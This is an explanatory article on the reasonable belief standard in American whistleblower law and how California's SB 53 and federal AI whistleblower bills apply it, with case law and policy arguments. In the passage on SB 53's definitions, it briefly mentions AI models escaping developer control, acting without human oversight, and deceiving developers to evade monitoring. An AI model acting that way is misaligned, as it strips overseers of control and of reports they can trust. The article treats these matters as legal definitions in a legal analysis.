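# The reasonable belief standard in AI whistleblower protection

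## What the standard requires and where it comes from

The reasonable belief standard in American whistleblower law sets how well founded a worker's suspicion must be before the law forbids her employer to punish her for reporting it. A worker who meets the standard is protected even if the crime or hazard she reported turns out not to exist. Congress adopted the standard for federal employees in 1978 and later used it in laws on corporate fraud, consumer products and railroads. Most bills written for workers at artificial intelligence (AI) companies also use it.

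People often loosely call the reasonable belief standard a "good faith" standard. Good faith normally means honesty, and an honest person can hold an unreasonable belief. Courts have therefore had to decide whether a given statute requires honesty alone or good grounds as well, and the answer has determined the outcome of cases.

### What a worker has to prove

Whistleblower statutes forbid retaliation, which means firing, demoting, threatening or otherwise punishing a worker for making a report. An employer can still fire that worker for unrelated reasons. *Sylvester v. Parexel International* (2011), a decision of the US Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears whistleblower appeals, sets out the elements of a claim. The worker must show that she made a report the law covers, called a protected disclosure, that her employer took action against her, and that the report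 contributed to that action. She must show that each element is more likely true than not. In railroad cases, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes New York, also requires proof that the employer knew about the report.

A disclosure is protected only if its content, recipient and basis all meet the statute's conditions. The belief standard applies to the basis, not to whether or why the employer punished the worker.

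The worker's burden in proving why her employer acted against her is fairly light. The Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that a corporate whistleblower need not show that her employer meant to retaliate, and the Second Circuit extended that ruling to railroad workers in *Ziparo v. CSX Transportation* (2025). The worker need only show that her report was one factor in the employer's decision, and close timing alone can be enough to show this. The employer still wins if it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

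The courts addressed belief and causation at different stages of Cody Ziparo's case against the railroad CSX. Ziparo was a freight conductor whose supervisors pressed him in 2016 to mark unfinished jobs as complete, which would raise their bonuses. He complained that the pressure was distracting crews and had become a safety problem. About a month after his formal complaint, a train struck a track switch that, according to CSX, he had left in the wrong position, and CSX fired him. In 2021 the Second Circuit ruled for him on belief. He then lost on causation in the trial court, but the Second Circuit sent the case back again in November 2025, partly because CSX had fired only six of the seventeen employees it charged with similar mistakes. By then, nine years after the firing, no jury had decided whether his complaint played any part in it.

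### Four possible tests

A legislature can set the bar for the worker's belief at four heights, from easiest to hardest:

1. Honest belief: the worker really thinks that what she reports is true.
2. Reasonable belief: she really thinks so, and a reasonable person with the same knowledge could think so too.
3. Actual violation: the employer did break the law.
4. Proof at the time of the report: the employer broke the law, and the worker could already prove it when she spoke up.

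Suppose a technician at a dairy reads a log showing that a cold store has been above the legal temperature for three nights. She tells the state food inspector, and the dairy fires her. The inspector then finds that the sensor was faulty and the milk had stayed cold. An honest belief rule would protect her, and so would a reasonable belief rule, because any competent technician could have read the log the same way. If a notice on the door had warned staff that the sensor was broken, the reasonable belief rule probably wouldn't protect her, but the honest belief rule still could if the court accepted that she had missed the notice. An actual-violation rule wouldn't protect her in either case, because the dairy broke no law.

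If the milk really had been warm, the actual-violation rule would protect her. A rule requiring proof at the time of the report still would not, unless she had stronger evidence than a log that day, such as laboratory samples.

Both of the harder tests have come up in practice. New York formerly required an actual violation. In *Sylvester*, the judge who first heard the case came close to requiring proof when he treated the workers' fraud allegations as speculative "until enforcement action is taken". The Administrative Review Board reversed him.

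### The wording of the older statutes

The oldest of the main provisions covers federal employees and is usually called the Whistleblower Protection Act, after a 1989 amendment. Its text is in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees § 2302*. It protects the disclosure of information that an employee "reasonably believes evidences" a violation of any law, rule or regulation, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The danger need not involve any breach of law. The statute expressly bars denying protection because of the employee's motive.

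That provision does not cover private companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of corporate scandals, applied the same key phrase to publicly traded companies. It protects reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes constitutes a violation" of federal rules on mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, or on fraud against shareholders. It does not separately protect reports of dangers. The Senate committee that reported on the bill wrote that it intended to apply "the normal reasonable person standard", which courts already used in many other areas of law.

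Congress used different language for railroad workers who report hazards. The Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA) has a "reasonably believes" clause for workers who assist investigations into lawbreaking, but its clause on hazards forbids punishing a worker for "reporting, in good faith, a hazardous safety or security condition". Trial courts had read a reasonableness requirement into those words too. In *Ziparo v. CSX Transp., Inc.* (2021), the Second Circuit reversed a ruling against Ziparo by a trial judge who thought no reasonable person could call his own stress a hazardous condition. The Second Circuit held that good faith describes a state of mind, and that a worker can hold an unreasonable belief in good faith. It pointed out that the trial courts had relied on cases about other statutes, including SOX, which contain the word "reasonably" where this clause does not.

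Weeks later, in *Monohon v. BNSF Railway Company* (2021), the Eighth Circuit also held that honest belief was enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Courts Clarify Federal Railroad Safety Act Employee Protection* (2022). BNSF had fired a track inspector after he argued that wearing a seatbelt in a rail-mounted truck was dangerous because it could slow his escape from an oncoming train. A jury found for him, but the trial judge overturned the verdict because he considered the inspector's belief unreasonable.

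The railroad act requires more of a worker who refuses to work because of a hazard than of one who only reports it. She must also show that a reasonable person in her place would have seen an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The requirement is stricter because a refusal burdens the railroad more than a complaint does. Reasonableness still matters for a simple report, because a jury that finds a belief absurd may well doubt that the worker held it.

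"Good faith" can also mean a proper motive. A worker may sincerely believe that a brake is faulty but report it mainly to hurt a supervisor she dislikes. The judges in *Ziparo* said that a report must not serve an improper purpose, but their decision did not depend on that point, and the Congressional Research Service expected parties to dispute it in future cases. States have tended to reject a motive test. Minnesota's legislature removed one that the state's courts had created, and Louisiana's Supreme Court read "good faith" in an environmental statute to mean only an honest belief.

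The Illinois Whistleblower Act protects a worker with a "good faith belief" that her employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety" (quoted in Bullock and Arnold's 2025 comment on AI whistleblower policy, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*). The description of the danger closely follows the federal employees' statute, while the required state of mind resembles the railroad act's. In ordinary usage, "good faith" would require only an honest belief, but a federal court's reading of the railroad act does not bind Illinois courts.

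California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects a worker who has "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses a violation of a law or regulation. Her protection depends on her grounds for that belief. The section covers public and private employees, and reports made inside the company as well as to the government. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written before California passed its own AI law, called it the most important existing protection for workers at the companies building the most advanced AI models. Its main gap is that it doesn't cover reports of dangers that are lawful. The institute gave the example of a company that releases a model after its own tests show that the model can help someone make a biological weapon. If the release broke no law, an employee who reported it to the government would have no claim under section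 1102.5, however good her evidence of the danger.

### How judges decide what is reasonable

The leading case for federal employees is the Federal Circuit's *Lachance v. White* (1999). John White, who managed education services at an Air Force base in Nevada, criticized new quality standards for the colleges that taught there, and his superiors moved him to another post. The Merit Systems Protection Board, the agency that hears federal employees' appeals, found his belief reasonable because he knew the programme well and colleagues in similar jobs agreed with him. The court held that this was not enough and that the test was whether a "disinterested observer" who had the key facts, both those White knew and those "readily ascertainable" by him, could reasonably see gross mismanagement in the government's actions.

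In that formula, "readily ascertainable" means that a worker cannot plead ignorance of facts she could easily have checked. "Could" means that her belief can be reasonable even if an observer might reasonably have concluded otherwise. When White's case returned to the Federal Circuit, the court upheld the dismissal of his claim because he had no reasonable belief that he was exposing gross mismanagement (*White v. Dep't of the Air Force*, 2004).

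The observer test still applies, and it has a firmer legal basis now that Congress has written it into the statute, which it did in 2012. The court also set a harsher rule, that judges should presume officials act properly unless there is "irrefragable proof to the contrary", meaning proof that nobody could refute. That rule no longer applies, because the U.S. Code now lets a whistleblower overcome any such presumption with "substantial evidence", a much easier standard to meet.

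The Labor Department's version of the standard takes more account of the individual worker. Kathy Sylvester and Theresa Neuschafer worked for Parexel, a company that tests drugs for manufacturers. They told managers that colleagues had made up the times of patients' tests and blood samples, and Parexel fired both of them in 2006. The Administrative Review Board held that a worker must actually believe that the conduct breaks a relevant law, and that her belief must be reasonable for someone with the same training and experience in the same circumstances. A worker's expertise can therefore help or hurt her case. For example, a court may expect more of a lawyer than of a nurse when deciding whether a belief about securities fraud was reasonable. The worker does not have to explain to her managers why her belief is reasonable. The board added that judges should rarely dismiss a case before hearing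 evidence, because these questions depend on the facts.

Some courts phrase the objective half more strictly. The Second Circuit has required that a reasonable person in the worker's position "would" have believed there was a violation, whereas *Lachance* uses "could". Taken literally, "would" leaves a worker unprotected whenever most reasonable people would have read the evidence differently. The authorities the board cited in *Sylvester* soften this by saying that a judge should leave the question to trial if reasonable minds could disagree.

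In *Sylvester*, the board also held that a report about a violation that has not happened yet qualifies if the employee "reasonably believes that the violation is likely to happen" and has facts to support that belief. This departed from earlier case law. *Reconstituted ARB Expanding Sarbanes Oxley Whistleblower Protections*, an account of the change by the law firm Littler, cites *Livingston v. Wyeth*, a 2008 decision in which the Fourth Circuit required a present violation and did not protect warnings about one that might occur if other things happened first.

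The board's decisions guide the Labor Department's judges but do not bind federal courts, and a SOX claimant can take her case to court if the department has not ruled within 180 days. The Third Circuit deferred to the board's view of future violations in *Wiest v. Lynch* (2013), but the Supreme Court abolished that kind of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Protection for a mistaken belief looks safer, because the Fourth and Fifth Circuits had both accepted it before the board ruled. For federal employees, the Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008) cites an earlier holding that a reasonable belief in an imminent violation is enough for protection.

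### When a danger is "substantial and specific"

A worker who reports a danger rather than a breach of law needs a reasonable belief about something harder to define. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told a *Washington Post* reporter that her force was too small to keep the public safe. The Interior Department removed her the next year. The Merit Systems Protection Board treated her remarks as one side of a policy dispute on which reasonable people could differ. In 2008 the Federal Circuit held that the board had wrongly applied the test for gross mismanagement to a report of danger. An employee may report a risk to the public even when it results from a policy choice.

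The court then said that whether a danger is serious and concrete enough depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it may come, and how bad it would be. The Federal Circuit applied the same factors in *Chambers v. DOI* (2010), when the case came back. The first two factors bear on whether the danger is specific, and the third bears on whether it is substantial. Harm that could arise only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify. The 2008 opinion uses an example from a 1978 Senate report, in which a nuclear engineer who reports that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate is protected, but an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains that the agency does too little for the environment is not.

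One of Chambers's statements easily met the standard. She had said that traffic accidents were increasing on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers were often on patrol instead of the recommended four. The Federal Circuit noted that she had named a cause and a consequence, and that the consequence had already occurred. Her experience in public safety made her belief more reasonable. Her remark that she had asked for $8 million more in the following year's budget was not protected because it did not by itself identify a danger.

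The factors remain in use. Midpage's *Standley v. MSPB*, a summary of a later Federal Circuit case, lists the 2008 *Chambers* ruling as the authority on them. The factors are easiest to satisfy when someone has already been hurt. In the earlier cases the court reviewed in 2010, successful employees included a man who coughed up blood after sandblasting and a designer who warned that body armour would not stop the mines soldiers faced. The court gave no formula for weighing the factors, so it is unclear how far the size of a possible disaster can make up for a low or unknown probability.

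## What the AI bills protect a worker for believing

The main AI whistleblower texts take their belief requirement almost unchanged from older statutes. The federal ones use "reasonably believes", as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does, and the California ones use "reasonable cause to believe", as section 1102.5 does. The texts differ much more in what the worker must believe, which workers they cover and who may receive the report.

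California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Its successor, SB 53, is the only text in the table below that has become law. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. The last row covers section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts).

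| Text | Belief required | What she must believe | Workers it protects | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (enrolled text) | Reasonable cause to believe | The developer broke the bill's safety rules, or an AI model poses an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", even if the developer obeyed the law | Employees and corporate officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risk of critical harm | State Attorney General or Labor Commissioner |
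| SB 53 | Reasonable cause to believe | The developer broke SB 53's transparency rules, or its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | State Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager over her, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Reasonably believes | Conduct is an AI violation (which includes mishandling a danger) or an AI security vulnerability | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague she reasonably believes can act on the problem |
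| Great American AI Act draft, section 113 | Reasonably believes | Conduct breaks federal law related to AI; perhaps also that it poses a danger | Same as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Same as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act |

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The federal bill does not require a worker to report in good faith, though summaries often describe it as protecting workers who do. The nearest phrase in the bill is "bad faith", which appears in the rule on when a worker can go to court. As under Sarbanes-Oxley, she can do so if the Labor Department has not ruled on her complaint within 180 days, unless her own bad faith caused the delay.

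The loose summary misleads, because the bill requires reasonable grounds as well as honesty and contains no test of motive.

The bill covers information about an actual violation or vulnerability, as well as conduct that the worker reasonably believes to be one. Read literally, the bill doesn't require a worker who turns out to be right to show that her belief was reasonable. The belief clause matters to a worker who was wrong, or who was right but can't prove it. In either case her report must be a "lawful act", so she would probably lose protection if, for example, she gave classified information to someone not cleared to see it.

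One of the two things a worker can report under the bill is an "AI violation". This means either any violation of federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The danger need not involve a breach of law, but the worker must reasonably believe that it exists and that the company has failed to respond appropriately.

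Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, consider the protection for reports of danger the most important part of the bill, because the law often lags behind new technology. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked for similar protection in a 2024 open letter, arguing that ordinary whistleblower laws did too little for them because many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

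The other thing she can report is an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise obtain "emerging" AI technology. To count as emerging, a system must be at least about as capable as the state of the art at the time. Suppose an engineer finds that a former contractor's password still opens the storage where her company keeps its best model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. She can report this without believing that anyone has used the password, that the company has broken a law, or that theft would cause any particular amount of harm. If the password opened only an old model that competitors had long since overtaken, this clause would not cover her report.

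The bill defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays the worker, so it would cover a hospital that uses AI as well as a company that develops it. It also includes former workers, because its sponsors wanted to stop the use of severance and nondisclosure agreements that, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2025), discourage current and former AI workers from going to the government. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign such agreements or lose equity they had already earned. The company apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. Under the bill, no contract could waive a worker's rights.

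### SB 53

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its retaliation section, Labor Code 1107.1 (reproduced on FindLaw), protects a covered employee who reports a breach of the transparency rules SB 53 created. It also protects an employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", but only if the danger results from a "catastrophic risk".

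The definitions are in section 1107, also on FindLaw. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
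- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from lawful federal activity and from information publicly available in much the same form elsewhere. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

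Under the federal bill, an employee who reports a danger must have reason to think it is serious and concrete. Under SB 53, she must also have reason to think the danger could reach one of the law's thresholds in one of the ways the law lists.

The worker must also be a covered employee, one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Those incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and stealing or tampering with model weights in a way that leads to injury or property damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The definition of a covered employee doesn't mention contractors or former employees. SB 1047 would have included contractors and unpaid advisers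 who worked on such risks.

SB 53 uses the phrase "believes in good faith" in its rules on internal reporting. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must run a process through which covered employees can report anonymously, and an employee may use it if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation. The ban on retaliation, however, requires reasonable cause. An employee could therefore be entitled to use the process on an honest hunch but have no claim under section 1107.1 if her employer identified her and fired her for it.

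Under section 1102.5, workers outside the covered group can still report violations of SB 53's transparency rules, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right. A salesperson who learns that her AI company broke those rules can report it, but SB 53 would not protect her for reporting a catastrophic risk that involved no violation of them.

### The puzzle in section 113

Most of section 113 repeats the AI Whistleblower Protection Act word for word, but its definition of an "AI violation" covers only breaches of federal law. It drops the clause on dangers and the separate category of security vulnerabilities. Obernolte was one of the earlier bill's two House sponsors.

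But the draft also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under paragraphs (8) and (9) of 5 U.S.C. 2302(b), the provision for federal employees. Paragraph (8) covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so the cross-reference may restore the protection that the definition leaves out.

The effect of section 113's cross-reference to paragraph (8) depends on what "under" means. Paragraph (8) protects disclosures by federal employees and applicants for federal jobs. If section 113 incorporates only the paragraph's list of subjects, a worker at a private AI company would be protected for reporting a danger that breaks no law, without having to show that the company had responded badly. If it incorporates the whole rule, including the limit to federal employees and applicants, the cross-reference adds nothing to her protection.

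Borrowing the subjects seems the better reading, because judges usually avoid interpretations that leave words without a purpose, and federal employees already have this protection. But it has odd results. Paragraph (8) also lists gross mismanagement and gross waste of funds, so an AI worker could report her employer's wasteful spending to Congress. Unlike the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, it does not separately list dangers to national security.

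The sponsors' summary points toward the narrower reading. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes section 113 as protecting reports of violations of "federal AI law" and does not mention dangers. A court would give the summary less weight than the text, but a worker deciding whether to report a danger could not safely assume that the draft covered her.

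Section 111 of the draft would narrow the gap at the biggest companies. It would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risk and securing model weights. A developer that ignored its plan would be breaking federal law, and an employee could report that under the definition as it stands.

The question matters more in California because section 121 of the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The bar would not apply to laws of general application, so section 1102.5 would still be enforceable. It also would not apply to state rules on activities that occur once a model is deployed. But SB 53's protection for reports of danger might not be enforceable, at least for models still in development, and a California safety researcher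 would then depend on the unclear wording of section 113.

### Where the bills stand

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people use them.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee on the day it was introduced. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, the wtfvote.us bill-tracking page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed the referral as the latest action.

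That month Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons filed a version of the bill as SA 6115, an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it on June 24 as "ordered to lie on the table", the usual entry for an amendment filed but not yet debated. The original bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027. The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft in June 2026, with no bill number.

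Two state bills from 2025 took a similar approach. Colorado's HB25-1212 would have protected workers at companies developing general-purpose AI models, but it failed that year. Illinois's HB 3506 combined whistleblower protection with mandatory safety protocols, but it stalled in committee.

### One report under three laws

Bullock and Arnold describe a company that trains a model that outperforms all of its competitors' models. A routine safety test shows that users who get around the model's safeguards can have it plan and carry out cyberattacks. The evaluators think these attacks could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to compete, the company releases the model with safeguards that its employees consider easy to evade, and publicly misstates the test results. An employee who knows the results reports them in confidence to a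 government agency, and the company fires her.

Because section 1102.5 does not cover lawful dangers, her best argument under it is that the company made a false public statement. When Bullock and Arnold published the example in June 2025, they doubted that existing law would give her any remedy. SB 53 has since improved her position by banning materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It also bans large developers from misstating whether they have followed their own published safety frameworks. She can report either kind of statement under section 1102.5 whatever her job is. She could also argue that the company broke general laws against deceptive business practices.

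SB 53's own protection is harder for her to use. If she ran the tests, she is probably a covered employee, but a colleague in marketing who saw the results would not be. She also has to connect the danger to a catastrophic risk, and tens of millions of dollars in damage is less than a tenth of the $1 billion threshold. She has a better chance of meeting the threshold for deaths and injuries, if she has grounds to think that an attack on a power grid, for example, could seriously hurt more than 50 people.

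SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directs the model through each step of an attack is arguably overseeing it. The clause on expert help for human attackers covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not cyberattacks. Such an attack might therefore fall outside the definition even if it caused $2 billion in damage.

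The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passed it, would give her the strongest claim. It sets no minimum for deaths or damage. The test results identify a particular danger to public safety, and releasing the model with weak safeguards looks like a failure to respond appropriately. The company could still argue that the harm was speculative because it depended on a criminal choosing to misuse the model. Bullock and Arnold accept that the bill probably wouldn't protect reports of highly speculative harms, or reports to journalists and watchdog groups.

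### If the tests were wrong

Now suppose the tests were faulty. The evaluators ran the attacks on a practice network whose defenses someone had accidentally switched off. Nearly all of the attacks would have failed against a properly defended network, so the model was never as dangerous as the employee reported.

Under the federal bill, she could no longer rely on the clause for actual violations, at least regarding the danger, because there was none for the company to mishandle. She would have to rely on what she reasonably believed. If she had no way of knowing about the fault, the results gave her the same grounds as accurate ones would have. Her claim would be much weaker if the fault was noted in a report she had read, or if she had set up the network herself and could easily have checked it.

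The allegedly false statement is a separate issue under section 1102.5. If the company announced that its tests had found no serious hacking ability, that was untrue regardless of how good the tests were. If it announced only that the model was safe, the statement may have turned out to be roughly correct. Either way, the question is whether, when she reported it, she had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the law.

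Her managers may also have discovered the fault before the release and ignored the results because of it. This would make the company's conduct look much better, but it would not make her belief unreasonable if nobody had told her. If they had explained the fault and shown her the evidence, she would need a good reason to keep trusting the tests.

A faulty test could help an employee under SB 53. Suppose a model can launch attacks without human oversight, and an error in the test software raises the estimated damage from $50 million to $2 billion. An evaluator who relied on the wrong figure could have reasonable cause to believe the model posed a catastrophic risk. If the software had worked and she had reported a real $50 million danger, with no prospect of mass casualties, SB 53's danger clause would not have protected her.

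## Whether belief should be enough without proof

Supporters of the reasonable belief standard accept that it may protect an evaluator who relied on a faulty test, because they think a stricter rule would also silence workers whose concerns are correct. Some employers' groups reply that the law should protect only reports of real violations.

### Why supporters do not ask for proof

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, according to Time, and six signed anonymously. They wrote that AI companies hold much non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to share it with governments. They said this left employees "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the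 public".

The letter asked for promises from companies, not a new statute, and it doesn't mention a standard of belief. It asked companies to set up anonymous channels to their boards, to regulators and to an independent expert body, and not to punish people who went public with confidential information after those channels had failed. But its complaint about unregulated risks is a reason not to require proof, since a worker can't prove a violation of a rule that doesn't exist.

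Even where a law may apply, its meaning can be unsettled. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. Its legality was uncertain at first, and lower courts approved some of its successors before the Supreme Court reversed them in 2005. An engineer who reported a service like that in its first year would have had to predict years of litigation to know whether an actual-violation rule protected her.

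A worker sees only part of the evidence. An evaluator may know that a model failed a safety test but not what another team did about it. Her employer holds the remaining records and decides whether anyone runs further tests.

The law can encourage a potential whistleblower to speak only if she can tell beforehand whether it will protect her. The Institute for Law & AI makes this point about protections that judges have created case by case, which even a lawyer often can't predict. An actual-violation rule has the same defect, as an example with invented numbers shows.

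Suppose an evaluator is 30% sure that her company has broken the law. She expects the company to fire her if she reports it, which would cost her $300,000 in pay. She assumes that a court would restore all of it if the law protected her. Under an actual-violation rule, she has a 70% chance of losing the money, so her expected loss is $210,000. If she could prove a real violation only two times in three, her chance of protection would fall to 20% and her expected loss would rise to $240,000. Under a reasonable belief rule, her protection depends on how good her grounds are. If a court is 90% likely to accept them, her expected loss is $30,000.

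The public may benefit greatly from a report even when a violation is less likely than not. If a violation would cause $10 million of damage that a prompt report could prevent, and the chance of a violation is 30%, the report is worth $3 million on average, minus the cost of investigating it.

The example also shows a weakness in the standard. Someone who thought a violation was less likely than not may struggle to testify that she actually believed there was one. The statutes don't specify a percentage. She would have a stronger case if she reported a danger, where the law covers dangers, because she could be quite certain that there was a 30% chance of serious harm.

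### New York's actual-violation rule

The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, presents the federal bill's standard as routine in its campaign page *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The group writes that a worker who believes in good faith that something is wrong need not prove it, and that "all whistleblower retaliation laws include this precedent". New York law did not apply this standard to private employers until January 26, 2022.

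Section 740 of New York's Labor Law formerly protected a worker who disclosed a practice "that is in violation of law, rule or regulation", but only if the violation also created a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Frank Bordell, a health physicist for General Electric at a nuclear laboratory, calculated that as many as seven employees might have received enough radiation to require a report to the US Department of Energy. His figures were preliminary, and by his account General Electric prevented the investigation that could have confirmed them. He told the department himself. The company suspended him three weeks later and fired him eight days after that.

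Bordell conceded that General Electric had not broken the law, and he lost in three courts. The second, the New York Appellate Division, agreed in *Frank L. Bordell v. General Electric Company* (1995) that a reasonable belief test would serve the statute's purpose. But the legislature had rejected three earlier bills containing that test. In 1986 it had also added the words "reasonably believes" to the equivalent law for public employees without changing section 740, which covered private employees. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, affirmed in *Bordell v. Gen. Elec. Co* (1996). For the next quarter of a century, a physicist with Bordell's evidence had a better claim in New York if he worked for the government rather than a private company.

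Other claimants failed in the same way. Pospis Law's *Court Dismisses Labor Law § 740 (Whistleblowing) Lawsuit Arising From Termination* (2016) describes a researcher who had complained to his supervisors about his work on a scented product containing formaldehyde. He alleged that his employer had told him to sniff the product without warning him what it contained, then fired him for complaining. The court dismissed his whistleblower claim, holding that he had to establish an actual violation.

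The rule also let employers cite regulators' later findings in their defense. In a case before the New York Supreme Court (2017), a trial court despite its name, a hospital argued that a worker's claim had to fail because federal safety inspectors had found nothing illegal in the waste disposal procedures he complained about. Workers can't know when they speak up what inspectors will conclude months later.

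*New York expands protections for whistleblowers* (Caffera, 2021) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment adding "reasonable belief" in October 2021. The amendment also separated the two parts of the old test, so a worker can now report either a suspected violation or a suspected danger.

Weak claims still fail under the new test. In *Cueto v Jura Pentium Inc* (2025), a woman told the New York Supreme Court that her employer had fired her for complaining that a visibly ill manager was coming to the office. The judge dismissed her case before trial. He did not think anyone could reasonably believe in 2024 that the company was breaking the law, because the state's pandemic orders had expired in 2021. He also found the alleged danger to the public too speculative.

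### The employers' objections

Bullock and Arnold noted in mid-2025 that the federal AI bill had met very little vocal opposition, so much of the employers' case has to come from the long fight over section 740. The Business Council of New York State, which lobbied against amending that section, called reasonable belief "a fuzzy, unclear standard" that would expose employers to a lawsuit whenever a worker wanted a court to judge her belief. In another memo, it warned that one bill's wording would cover "every arguable impropriety that an employee can conjure".

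The objection has more force in AI than in most industries because the experts disagree so widely. Two competent evaluators can look at the same test result and disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon. If the test is whether a disinterested observer *could* share the worker's belief, both evaluators' beliefs may meet it, and the company can't be sure which reports it can safely treat as baseless. In advice to employers about the federal bill, the law firm Fisher Phillips expected complaints about biased algorithms, inadequate safeguards and "other subjective concerns".

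Under an actual-violation rule, much of this uncertainty remains, and the worker bears it. The company is better able to bear it because it can avoid liability by not punishing her for the report. It can also keep records showing that it had another reason to discipline her, which Fisher Phillips recommends as one of the best defenses. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) proposes a government office that could advise workers on whether they have reasonable cause before they report.

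Employers also have to pay to defend claims that fail, and may settle a weak one because a trial would cost more. A stricter test would let them win some of these cases sooner. The savings are uncertain, though. Bordell's case went through three courts under the stricter rule, and the judge in *Cueto* ended a weak claim without a trial under the looser one.

More troublingly, workers may use the law to protect themselves from being fired for poor performance. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) quotes a practitioner who complained of whistleblowers raising issues "to gain personal protection for marginal performance". A worker who expects to lose her job has a reason to look for a violation to report. If she knows that her accusation is false, the reasonable belief standard doesn't protect her, but her employer may find it hard to show what she knew. If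 she has good grounds but selfish motives, the standard does protect her, and supporters think it should, because the information is just as useful to an investigator.

A disclosure can do more harm to an AI company if it reveals a trade secret, such as a training method or a model's weights. A trade secret is information that is valuable because a company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The Institute for Law & AI accepts that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain its rivals' secrets by hiring their staff. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it.

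To prevent leaks without requiring the worker to be right, the institute proposes restricting who may receive a report, if necessary to one government office equipped to handle sensitive material. Requiring proof might even make leaks worse, since workers would have reason to copy more confidential files before speaking. But restricting recipients conflicts with part of what the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for, which was the freedom to go to the public when other channels failed.

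Federal trade secret law already protects some disclosures based on suspicion without proof. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity from civil and criminal liability to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

That wording leaves out dangers that don't involve breaking the law. An evaluator who gave a federal agency secret technical details of a lawful but dangerous model might have no immunity if her company sued her. The company could also argue that revealing the secrets was not a "lawful act" and that she had therefore lost the protection of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. She could reduce the risk by describing the danger without the technical details, though investigators might find her report harder to check.

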